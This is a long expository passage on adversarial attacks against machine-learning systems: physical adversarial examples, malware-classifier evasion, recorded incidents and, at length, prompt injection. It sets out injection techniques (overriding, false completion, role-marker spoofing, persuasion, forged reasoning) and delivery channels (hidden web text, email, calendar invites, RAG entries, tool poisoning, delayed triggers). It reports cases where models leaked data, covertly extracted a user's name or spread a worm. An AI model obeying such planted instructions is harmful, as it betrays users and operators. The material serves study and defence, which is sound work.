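T is a range of conditions the attacker expects, such as rotations, distances and light levels. At each step the attacker samples several of them, computes the gradient through each transformed image, and moves δ in the average direction. Details that help from only one angle mostly average out, leaving a pattern that works moderately well from all angles. This pattern is usually larger and more visible than a digital perturbation. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, used it to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most viewpoints.

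In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues had already used a simpler form of the same idea against face-recognition networks whose weights they knew. They printed coloured patterns on paper and fixed them to the front of ordinary eyeglass frames. They optimised each pattern over several photographs of the wearer, and penalised abrupt colour changes, which cameras blur, and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. When three of the researchers wore the frames, the networks failed to recognise them in at least 80 per cent of the photographs. Impersonating a chosen person was much less reliable, with success rates from about 16 to 100 per cent depending on the wearer and the target. They took the photographs in a room without outside windows, so the light hardly varied.

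Kevin Eykholt and colleagues tested an attack outdoors in 2018. To design the perturbation, they combined photographs of a real stop sign from different distances and angles with simulated variations, and they confined it to a few rectangles that could pass for stickers or graffiti. With black and white stickers on the sign, their classifier labelled it a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of video frames taken from a moving car. Here too, the attackers had access to the model's weights. The classifier also received a cropped picture of the sign, so the test didn't cover how a car finds a sign in the scene or acts on the classification.

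#### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented in February 2025). They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024 past doctored stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. The attacks were meant to stop the car from detecting the sign. The researchers used three published attack methods and computed the attacks on two publicly available detectors, because the cars' own software is closed. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations to test, and the researchers drove each one three times.

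Two of the 30 combinations succeeded on every run and the rest failed on every run, for an overall success rate of 6.67 per cent. Both successes were against the stop-sign display of the same car. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between academic models. Those figures were also a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on all four cars, though its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it. RP2, the method from the road-sign research, had the lowest rate, 18.9 per cent, but accounted for one of the successes. None of the inventors had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the methods, and their versions did about as well as the originals or better in the original test conditions.

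They suggest that this is partly because of how cars store the signs they detect. In three of the four models, a sign shown for one second and then hidden for a minute still registered when the car drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. A hiding attack that works 90 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds in 35 per cent of drives (0.9¹⁰), while a fake sign that works only 10 per cent of the time at each moment succeeds in 65 per cent. Earlier papers had averaged success over video frames, which makes the hiding attack look far better than the fake sign. When Wang and colleagues recalculated, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker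 had the weights.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that failed twice has it. The road tests also covered only hiding attacks, which memory makes harder. Memory makes fake-sign attacks easier, so the low success rate in these tests offers little reassurance about them.

#### Faces and voices

Physical attacks on face and speaker recognition have similar limits. Raff and colleagues review a printed sticker, worn on a hat, that stops a face-recognition network from identifying the wearer. It was much less effective against other recognition models, and the patterned sticker could make a guard suspicious. They also review an attack on speaker verification that plays a computed sound while the impostor talks. It apparently requires a room of known size and contents and a set distance between speaker and microphone.

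An attacker can avoid these difficulties by replacing the camera's output. In a 2024 exercise documented by MITRE, a team from the identity-verification company iProov fed face-swapped imagery directly into a mobile face check. The imagery passed the liveness tests, which are meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the phone. An image that bypasses the camera does not have to work across changes of angle or light, so an attacker who controls the phone has little need for expectation over transformation.

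### Files that must still work

An attacker can change any pixel in an image as long as a person doesn't notice. With malware, nobody looks at the program's bytes, so the attacker can add megabytes of them, and a limit on the size of the change, such as ε, means little. But the attacker cannot change many of the existing bytes, because one wrong value can stop the program from running.

Malware classifiers add another difficulty because many work from a list of features extracted from the file, such as its text strings. An attacker may calculate which feature values would look harmless and then find that no working program has them. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, notes that gradient attacks are still possible when the extraction step has no gradient, if the attacker can build a real file with the calculated features. The easiest solution is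 to add material that the program never uses, much as the 2013 attack on PDF classifiers only added keywords. Spammers have more freedom to change a message, but it must still persuade its reader and carry its link. Raff and colleagues trace padding spam with innocent words to a 2005 paper on "good word" attacks.

The best-known attack on a commercial product used the same trick. In 2019 researchers at the security company Skylight found a string that, when appended to malicious files, made Cylance's learned malware detector pass them as harmless. The same string worked on many different files, so an attacker would have to do the difficult work only once. According to Raff and colleagues, the researchers had taken the product apart and found material that it associated with trusted software. Anyone could have done this, because Cylance sold a version to home users. Raff and colleagues argue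 that most companies can manage without robust models, but they count this among the cases where a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. They report that Cylance's fix included one.

Attackers may not need a copy of the product. Also in 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security used the scores that Proofpoint's email filter assigned to messages to train a copy of its model, then used what they learned to get emails past the live filter. Two years later, a team at Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detection models, knowing which features it used but not its weights. MITRE, which lists both attacks as exercises, reports that most of the files the Kaspersky team modified evaded detection. Evading one model may still not be enough to evade the whole product. Raff and colleagues rate the Proofpoint attack as low risk because it left other parts of the detection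 system untouched.

Network intrusion detectors are harder to attack in this way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that these detectors are not built for outsiders to query, so an attacker gets no stream of replies to learn from. The features they measure are also closely linked, so changing one tends to change others.

### Recorded incidents

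Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far. MITRE labels each case study in ATLAS as an exercise or an incident, and five of those labeled incidents involve someone trying to get past a model already in use.

| Incident | Misleading input | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Imagery fed to a face check through a hijacked camera | $77 million collected on false invoices |
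| ID.me, 2020–21 | Forged licences and selfies showing the same wig | At least $3.4 million in benefits |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Brand logos altered by hand | Logo model fooled, but other components caught the pages |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Generated identity documents and selfie videos | Criminals could buy the tool; the entry gives no count of frauds |
| Skynet malware, 2025 | A prompt injection aimed at language models that analyse malware | No effect on the models that researchers tested |

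Both large losses came from attacks on identity checks. In Shanghai, two people set up a shell company and sent invoices through the government's tax system, which verified users by face. According to Raff and colleagues, the pair used deepfakes to animate stolen photographs so that the faces would respond like a live person's.

The ID.me fraudster used less technology. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, and the state approved dozens of them. A court later sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The software may well have matched the faces correctly each time, since the licence and the selfie did show the same man. He evaded the identity check because it accepted the forged licences,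 and a perfectly robust face-recognition model would not have prevented that.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

None of MITRE's five descriptions mentions a computed perturbation. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers of systems that use machine learning generally rely on simple tactics instead, and that security practitioners have therefore given little priority to the defences researchers propose.

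Apruzzese and colleagues draw their evidence partly from a phishing detector in commercial use. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small group of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The evasion techniques had been known for decades. MITRE's logo incident comes from this study, so it cannot count as separate support for the study's conclusion.

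A second case study describes how Facebook filters spam. The system has several layers, each combining learned models with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attacks by repeated query. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layers, which few events reach. A query attack needs immediate replies from one model, but an attacker here gets delayed replies from several models and cannot tell which one caused the rejection.

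The third looks at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more time. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, none counted human effort and three gave a monetary cost.

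The phishing study examined pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector classified it as legitimate with high confidence, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does when κ is high. Incident databases similarly miss evasions that nobody notices. The "abundant real-world evidence" cited in the abstract does show that simple tactics are common and often work, but it cannot show that gradient attacks are absent. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

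Newer evidence mostly supports them, though there is less of it than the number of papers repeating the claim suggests. The 2026 paper on intrusion detectors repeats the claim, citing Apruzzese and colleagues, but adds no incidents of its own. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the same objection to its own method, which uses gradients to choose which positions in a file to change, but argues that an attacker could pick changes at random, test them and keep the best. If so, the absence of gradients in real attacks would be little reassurance, because random search can exploit the same weakness with more attempts.

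ProKYC and Skynet are more useful as evidence because both are later than the original study and neither came from it. Skynet's author wrote a plain instruction to the model and hoped it would work, which fits the idea that real attackers guess. ProKYC fits less well, because generating a convincing video of a nonexistent face takes advanced machine learning, although the buyer needs none of it. If sellers can package deepfakes this way, they could presumably package gradient attacks too, and then the difficulty of the mathematics would not protect anyone. Sellers would still have less reason to do so, because easier methods work.

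Raff and colleagues make that argument in detail. They reviewed eight supposed real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS, and found that in nearly every case the attacker had an easier route or the defender had a remedy outside machine learning. For example, a malware author can run a program through a packer, a standard tool that scrambles its contents, without studying the classifier. Their review relies on their judgement of known cases, so it also misses attacks that nobody noticed.

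They also work out when a robust model is worth using. Suppose a share p of inputs are attacks, and on ordinary inputs a standard model has accuracy A and a robust one has accuracy A − z. If every attack fools the standard model, attacks don't lower the robust model's accuracy, and all errors are equally bad, the two models break even at z = A × p. With 95 per cent accuracy and attacks making up 1 per cent of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, before counting the cost of training it. Robust models have usually lost more than that.

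The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs, which Raff and colleagues call unrealistic. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model can lose almost 48 points under the same equation. A bank or a tax office may well be in that position, and Raff and colleagues list governments and financial institutions among those that should take robustness seriously. They also expect that as companies close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest one left.

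A survey of 271 practitioners, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied kinds of attack with how companies use AI. It found that all six could apply in practice, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders rarely have.

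## Why language models follow instructions planted in their input

In the mail-assistant example, the attack worked only if the model treated a passage in a stranger's email as an instruction. A model can make that mistake because of how it receives text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. When the employee asks for a summary of supplier mail, the application joins the operator's system prompt, her request and the retrieved messages into one long sequence of tokens. From that sequence the model computes the probability of each possible next token:

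p(next token | system prompt, request, retrieved messages)

The software running a language model picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The operator's rules and a stranger's email are parts of the same input, and the same weights process both.

Developers put special tokens called role markers around each part of a model's input to show where it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and tool output, which includes web pages and emails. The system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Models learn this ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy, from training examples.

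A role marker is only another token, and training determines how strongly it influences the model's later computations. An operating system blocks unauthorized access to a protected file regardless of the request's wording, but a language model has no comparable check to stop a sentence in an email from influencing its reply.

A model can follow instructions in its input even when no attacker planted them. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up a simulated email client with the small model Phi-3. They told it to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. In one email, about a team-building event, the sender asked a human colleague for a confirmation, and the model issued a command to send one.

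### The first reports and the name

According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company found the prompt injection flaw in classification tasks on GPT-3 and privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble kept the report private until 22 September, after others had found and published the flaw.

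On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, when asked to translate a text, followed an instruction in the text instead. It did so even after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, but Willison's post made it popular. Willison also explained that developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and a customer's text into one string, so any customer could do what Goodside had done.

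Three days later, a recruitment startup launched a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and make threats. As one of the first fixes, Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a structured format, but another user found a way around it. Others suggested asking a model whether an injection had taken place, but an attacker could include instructions for that model too. Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection".

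In *Ignore Previous Prompt* (November 2022), Perez and Ribeiro tested two kinds of attack on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen string, and in prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print the application's instructions. Their best handwritten attacks succeeded 58.6 per cent of the time at hijacking and 23.6 per cent at leaking. The same hijacking attack succeeded only 13.8 per cent of the time on the weakest GPT-3 model they tested. Hijacking succeeded 70 per cent of the time when the chosen string was harmless and 49 per cent when it was violent.

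### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

An SQL injection is possible when a website pastes a visitor's username into a command written in SQL, the database language. Punctuation in the username can end the name early, and the database then runs whatever follows as a command. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as a value, whatever characters it contains.

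Willison hoped for the same remedy in language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model already had separate fields for "instruction" and "input", but injections placed in the input field still worked. Separate fields in the interface do little to prevent injection if the model then receives their contents as one sequence. In April 2023 Willison added a note that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture.

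David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing the two leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database has different operations for running a command and storing a value, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, marking data and training models to prefer real instructions are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

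David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they cannot fully repair a language model and should instead limit what it can do when an injection succeeds. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built on databases without protection, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from AI applications.

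A complete fix is also hard because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that settles whether a string is a command. The status of a sentence in an email depends on what the user wants. "Please return the signed form by Friday" is data if she has asked for a summary, but it may be something the assistant should act on if she has asked it to deal with her mail. Even a model that always knew which text came from outside would still have to decide which outside requests she wanted carried out.

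### What injected text exploits

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the attack a formal description. The user has a target task with an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The application joins the two and sends them to the model f, which returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ, and can change the user's data but not the user's instruction. An attack A is a method of producing compromised data:

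x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The attack succeeds if f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃) carries out the injected task instead of the target task. Suppose a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years of relevant experience. The instruction sᵗ is her question, xᵗ is the résumé, and x̃ is the résumé with an added passage that dictates the answer. In the simplest attack, A appends the injected task to the data. The other attacks also add text to make the model more likely to carry out that task.

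In **overriding**, the planted text tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Users often change their minds in ordinary conversations, and a helpful model should then follow the later request. Overriding probably exploits the model's tendency to do so, although the new instruction comes from someone other than the user.

An attacker can **claim that the task is finished** by placing a made-up answer to the user's request before the injected instruction. In training conversations, a new request normally follows a completed answer, so the injected instruction looks like the next request. The attacker can forge a specific answer if they know the user's task, or use a general statement that the work is done if they don't.

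**Imitating role markers** makes outside text look like a more authoritative part of the conversation. *SoK*, the taxonomy of injection techniques, classifies forged system prompts, tool results and conversation history as spoofed context. Providers control the real markers, so attackers generally have to rely on wording and layout. A simpler technique uses line breaks or special characters to suggest that one part of the input has ended and another has begun. *TopicAttack* (2025) also describes a version that simulates deleting the preceding text.

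**Persuasion** gives the model a reason to comply, such as a supposed policy or a claim that everyone else has complied. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined seven principles of human persuasion with five known ways of manipulating language models. They planted the resulting texts in copies of six popular websites and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 25 per cent of 3,780 runs, with rates ranging from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Each principle appeared equally often, so the published shares of successful attacks imply success rates of about 32 per cent for social proof (the claim that others have done it) and about 18 per cent for unity (an appeal to shared identity). All the injections in the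 main test used some form of persuasion, so the test can't show how much persuasion adds to a plain instruction.

**Blending** makes the injected instruction look like part of the user's task, and an agent has to act on text relevant to that task to do its job. If the user has asked about a dinner in her calendar, the planted text might refer to that dinner instead of to "content" in general. In a separate experiment, Korgul and colleagues found that such tailoring raised the attack's success rate up to nearly sixfold. *TopicAttack* uses a transition from the document's subject to the attacker's to make the instruction less abrupt.

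Liu and colleagues compared some of these methods on GPT-4, using seven language tasks as both target and injected tasks, and scored how well the model performed the injected task. Simply appending the task gave an average score of 0.62. Adding text to override the original instruction gave 0.65, adding special characters 0.66, and falsely claiming that the original task was complete 0.70. An attack that combined the last three methods averaged 0.75, calculated from the paper's results for each target task. GPT-4 averaged 0.76 when it was given the same tasks as ordinary instructions. It therefore performed them almost as well under the combined attack as for a legitimate user, even though the researchers had put the real instruction in the system role and the data in the user role.

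The combined attack also tended to work better on larger models. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models follow instructions better, including injected ones, which would fit Perez and Ribeiro's results. With only ten models, though, the correlation of 0.63 is of borderline statistical significance.

No family of attack is best on every model. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) tested three small open models without defences, with these success rates for indirect injections:

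| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction simply appended | 11% | 92% | 86% |
| Overriding | 53% | 96% | 91% |
| Special characters | 88% | 100% | 82% |
| False completion | 75% | 100% | 95% |
| Combined | 86% | 100% | 92% |

Special characters worked best on Llama 3 and worst on its successor, Llama 3.1. On Qwen2 the method hardly mattered, because the model followed almost any instruction in the data. A test that uses only one family of methods can therefore make a vulnerable model look safe. All these models are old, and the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

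### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

An attack's success depends on both the model and the attacker's skill. Zverev and colleagues wanted to measure the model alone, so they used harmless questions and no tricks. They treat a language model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They then place the same short request, called a probe, in each input in turn and compare the results:

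separation = the average difference between g(s, x + d) and g(s + x, d)

Here s is the task, d is the data and x is the probe. A model that joins its two inputs would give the same output either way and score zero, while one that never treats data as instructions should usually give very different outputs.

Nobody can calculate this average over all possible texts, so Zverev and colleagues check the model's output for a word that should appear only if the model carries out the probe. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The sentiment task doesn't call for the word "murder", but a model that answers the question will almost certainly use it.

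The practical score is the share of probes that produce the word when placed among the instructions but not when placed in the data, out of all those that produce it when placed among the instructions. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 probes placed among the instructions, and still answers 540 of those 900 when they are placed in the data. Its separation score is 360/900, or 40 per cent. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes the model answers when they are among the instructions, here 90 per cent. Without it, a model that followed few instructions of any kind could look secure.

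Zverev and colleagues built a dataset of 9,160 such cases, called SEP, and found that no model they tested reached high separation. Better prompts and fine-tuning either failed to improve separation much or made the models less useful. The researchers told GPT-4 in its prompt never to treat the data as instructions, so answering even a harmless question about crows was a mistake under the test's rules.

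The SEP test uses plainly worded questions that aren't designed to fool the model, so a low score is strong evidence of a weakness, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model would withstand an attacker. This matters for *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation of instructions from data into the model's architecture and uses the SEP score as its main measure of success.

### How models represent roles internally

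A model that follows an instruction in a web page may have processed the instruction as if it came from the user, or it may have represented its source correctly and followed it anyway. The output looks the same in both cases. Ye and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by examining activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token.

Researchers took ordinary web passages and put each one inside the markers for each of the five roles in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. It also worked on real conversations. In a chat about gardening with the open model gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning, compared with 3 per cent for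 the user's text.

When Ye and colleagues removed all the markers, the probe still gave the reasoning an 83 per cent probability of being reasoning. When they marked the whole conversation as user text, that probability was 85 per cent, and the probability that the passage was the user's was only 2 per cent. The probe had learned from markers alone, yet it responded to style. On other models, text that sounded like a user but carried tool markers scored below 20 per cent as tool output. Ye and colleagues conclude that models represent "marked as this role" and "sounds like this role" in the same way, and that style overrides the markers when the two conflict, which they call role confusion.

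To test whether role confusion affects behaviour, researchers placed forged reasoning, written in a model's own style, in user messages and web pages. The forgery argued that the model should comply with a harmful request. The six OpenAI models tested almost never complied with the bare requests or with standard jailbreaks. With the forgery, three of them complied in more than 80 per cent of cases, and the GPT-5 models complied in 17 to 52 per cent. Absurd arguments succeeded 60 per cent of the time and plausible ones 63 per cent, which suggests that the models were not weighing the argument. When another model rewrote the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

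The rewriting experiment is better evidence than the probe readings because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect, although rewriting may have altered more than style. The probe readings still predict how often injections succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data with ordinary injections, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the probe measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most.

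*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tested similar probes as detectors on two other model families, measuring how closely the model's internal representation of untrusted text resembled that of a system prompt. The two AUROC scores for each model were 0.82 and 0.63 for Qwen, and 0.80 and 0.76 for Gemma. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this test exploratory, and the setting differed from Ye and colleagues'. The signal still seems to exist beyond the original models, but it is too weak to rely on alone.

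### Whether the flaw is structural

Many security specialists consider prompt injection a structural flaw. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attributes it to the transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models, which processes instructions and untrusted data in the same context. David C and Ye et al. also call the problem fundamental or structural. This can mean simply that the architecture enforces no boundary between instructions and data, which follows from how models process text and needs no experiment to confirm. It can also mean, more strongly, that no amount of training will make such a model reliably resist injection.

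Establishing the stronger claim would take a proof that covers every model of this kind, or at least a long record of informed attackers breaking each newly trained model. Part of that record exists. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human attackers achieved success rates near 100 per cent against models that had scored almost perfectly on injection benchmarks. Their own probe results are weaker evidence than the word "structural" implies, because they come from particular models after particular training. A model trained differently might represent markers and style separately, and a role probe could detect that.

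The opposing view is that training can make successful injections rare, even without an enforced boundary. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Ye and colleagues' own baseline test, in which a standard injection in a web page made most models leak a file in only 0 to 2 per cent of attempts. In 2023, GPT-4 had performed injected tasks almost as well as requested ones. The two tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but it seems likely to be large. However, when Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to the same injection, it succeeded in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts on every model.

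One explanation distinguishes role perception from attack memorisation. A model that recognises a web page as outside data can ignore any command in it, however new the wording, whereas a model that has only learned what attacks look like will refuse familiar ones and may follow new ones. Low success rates on known attacks are consistent with both explanations. People who defend training as a solution would therefore need to show that the model remains useful and that success rates stay low on kinds of attack that were absent from training, chosen by people who know the defence. Llama 4 Maverick followed only 17 per cent of the injections in Korgul and colleagues' benchmark, but it also completed only 22 per cent of the ordinary tasks.

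The acceptable success rate for an attack depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* recommends this average as a measure of the attacker's effort. If p is 1 per cent, the average is 100 attempts, and an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated copies of one email may all fail for the same reason, so the real chance could be lower.

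Both sides can be right, since training may make a flaw rare even if it cannot remove it. A company might accept an occasional bad summary from an assistant that can only read mail, but not an occasional leaked contract from one that can also send mail. According to David C, a proposed system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

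## How planted instructions reach a model

An attacker can exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions only by getting an instruction into its context window. An attacker who is also the user can type it in. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tested how someone with no access to the conversation could deliver the text.

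Researchers built a chat application on GPT-4 with tools for searching the web, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. The tools returned prepared content instead of accessing real mailboxes or websites. The researchers also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display, and Bing Chat followed them.

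In one test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but left the tactics to the model. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. On learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link containing a code made from that name.

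Bing Chat normally ended a conversation when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed similar text from a web page. In most cases it also kept following the injection for the rest of the conversation. Greshake and colleagues report examples but no success rates, so their work shows which routes an attack could take but not how often it would succeed.

### The channels

The channels differ in who can write to them, how much of the text the user sees, and what an attacker can gain.

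#### Web pages

Anyone can publish a web page, and many sites let anyone add a comment or review. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the page retrieved, which may take the same tricks that push pages up search rankings.

A browser displays a page according to its styling rules, but a language model usually gets the text without the styling. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a typical arrangement in which a separate program extracts all the text from a page, visible or not, and passes it to the model. White text on a white background, text in a zero-size font and text positioned far off the screen therefore all reach the model as ordinary text. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes pages that use a script to assemble the instruction after loading, so that a scanner reading only the original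 source does not find it. Other attackers put the instruction after the # sign in a link to a legitimate site, so they do not need to control the site.

Attackers don't have to hide the text. Unit 42 found that a site impersonating a betting company had printed its instruction visibly in the footer, where few visitors look.

If the assistant can only summarise, the attacker can influence what the user reads. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries and slant its answers towards a chosen political view. If an agent can also make purchases or run commands, the same page can get it to do so.

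#### Mail and calendar entries

An attacker can email planted instructions to any address they know, without waiting for a search engine to find them. The recipient sees the formatted message, while the assistant may also read hidden parts of its source. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a test by researchers at the security company Forcepoint on a single summariser with no protection against injection. They set their criteria for success in advance and ran ordinary and doctored emails through the summariser. The hidden text hijacked it every time, but a result from an undefended system is weak evidence about commercial ones.

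Email is useful to attackers because an assistant that reads a mailbox can see private material and can often send messages. Greshake and colleagues used this to build a worm in the GPT-4 application. The model read an email containing an injection, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the injection to them, so that another assistant reading their mail could do the same.

Calendar invitations can also carry planted instructions. Many calendars list an invitation before the recipient has accepted it, so an assistant asked about the week ahead reads the invitation's title and description along with the real appointments.

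#### Shared documents

Colleagues, contractors and customers can all add text to some part of a company's files, even if only by opening a support ticket. Many assistants search these files with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the context window. An attacker therefore has to write a passage that the search will rank as relevant to a question someone is likely to ask.

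MITRE's ATLAS lists a refinement called "False RAG Entry Injection". The attacker puts text inside a real document that imitates a separate search result, with an invented title, author and date. The model may treat it as a second document. The false document does not exist as a file, so monitoring tools miss it and an administrator cannot delete it directly.

Users see only an answer, perhaps with a citation, so the attacker's claims carry the credibility of the company's own records. The attacker can also use an injection to tell the assistant to omit a particular document or source from its answers, and users cannot easily notice the omission.

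#### Code repositories

Anyone can publish a software package, and on most public projects anyone can report a bug. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in a comment inside a package and opened the package in an editor that used GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant. The instructions changed Copilot's suggestions, but the effect was much weaker when the package was part of a larger program, where the software that selects snippets for the model had more files to choose from.

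They conceded that importing a package already lets its author run code on the developer's machine, so the injection added little except that automated tests could not detect it. This argument is weaker for current coding agents, which read files and bug reports and run commands. A developer may ask an agent to look at a bug report from a stranger whose package they would never install.

#### Tool descriptions and tool output

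An agent learns how to use a tool from a short description written by the tool's developer. The application usually loads these descriptions into the context window before the conversation starts, so an instruction in one of them can affect the model even if it never uses that tool. Users often see only the tool's name. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such an attack, which it called tool poisoning. It used a harmless-looking tool whose description contained instructions for the agent to read private files and pass on their contents. A developer can also change the description after the user has approved the tool.

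Tool output comes from whoever wrote the data that the tool returns. If a customer types a malicious instruction into the address field, a legitimate customer-records tool will return it. Checking who developed each tool therefore doesn't protect against instructions planted in the data.

#### Images and audio

An attacker can write instructions into an image in colours too faint for a person to notice, or put them in the metadata of a photograph or sound file. MITRE lists both as ways to hide a prompt. The user sees a photograph or hears a song, and a filter that checks only text may let the file through. Researchers have also computed images that steer a model without containing any readable words. The file still has to arrive by web page, mail or upload, so what the attacker gains depends mostly on that channel.

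### Injections that wait for a trigger

An indirect injection has no effect until a model reads it. In November 2025, MITRE added a separate ATLAS entry for triggered injections, which take effect when a particular user action or system event occurs. In some cases the event also starts the agent. For example, if a company has set an agent to process each new support ticket, an attacker can start it by filing a ticket and doesn't need an employee to ask the right question.

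Some planted instructions tell the model to wait for a later event before acting. Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair demonstrated this in 2025 by planting instructions in calendar invitations read by Google's Gemini assistant. Gemini summarized the user's upcoming events when asked. When the user later typed an ordinary word such as "thanks", Gemini operated a device in their home. The delay helps the attacker because an application may allow sensitive actions only in response to a message from the user, and the "thanks" counts as one. The delay also makes the cause harder to trace.

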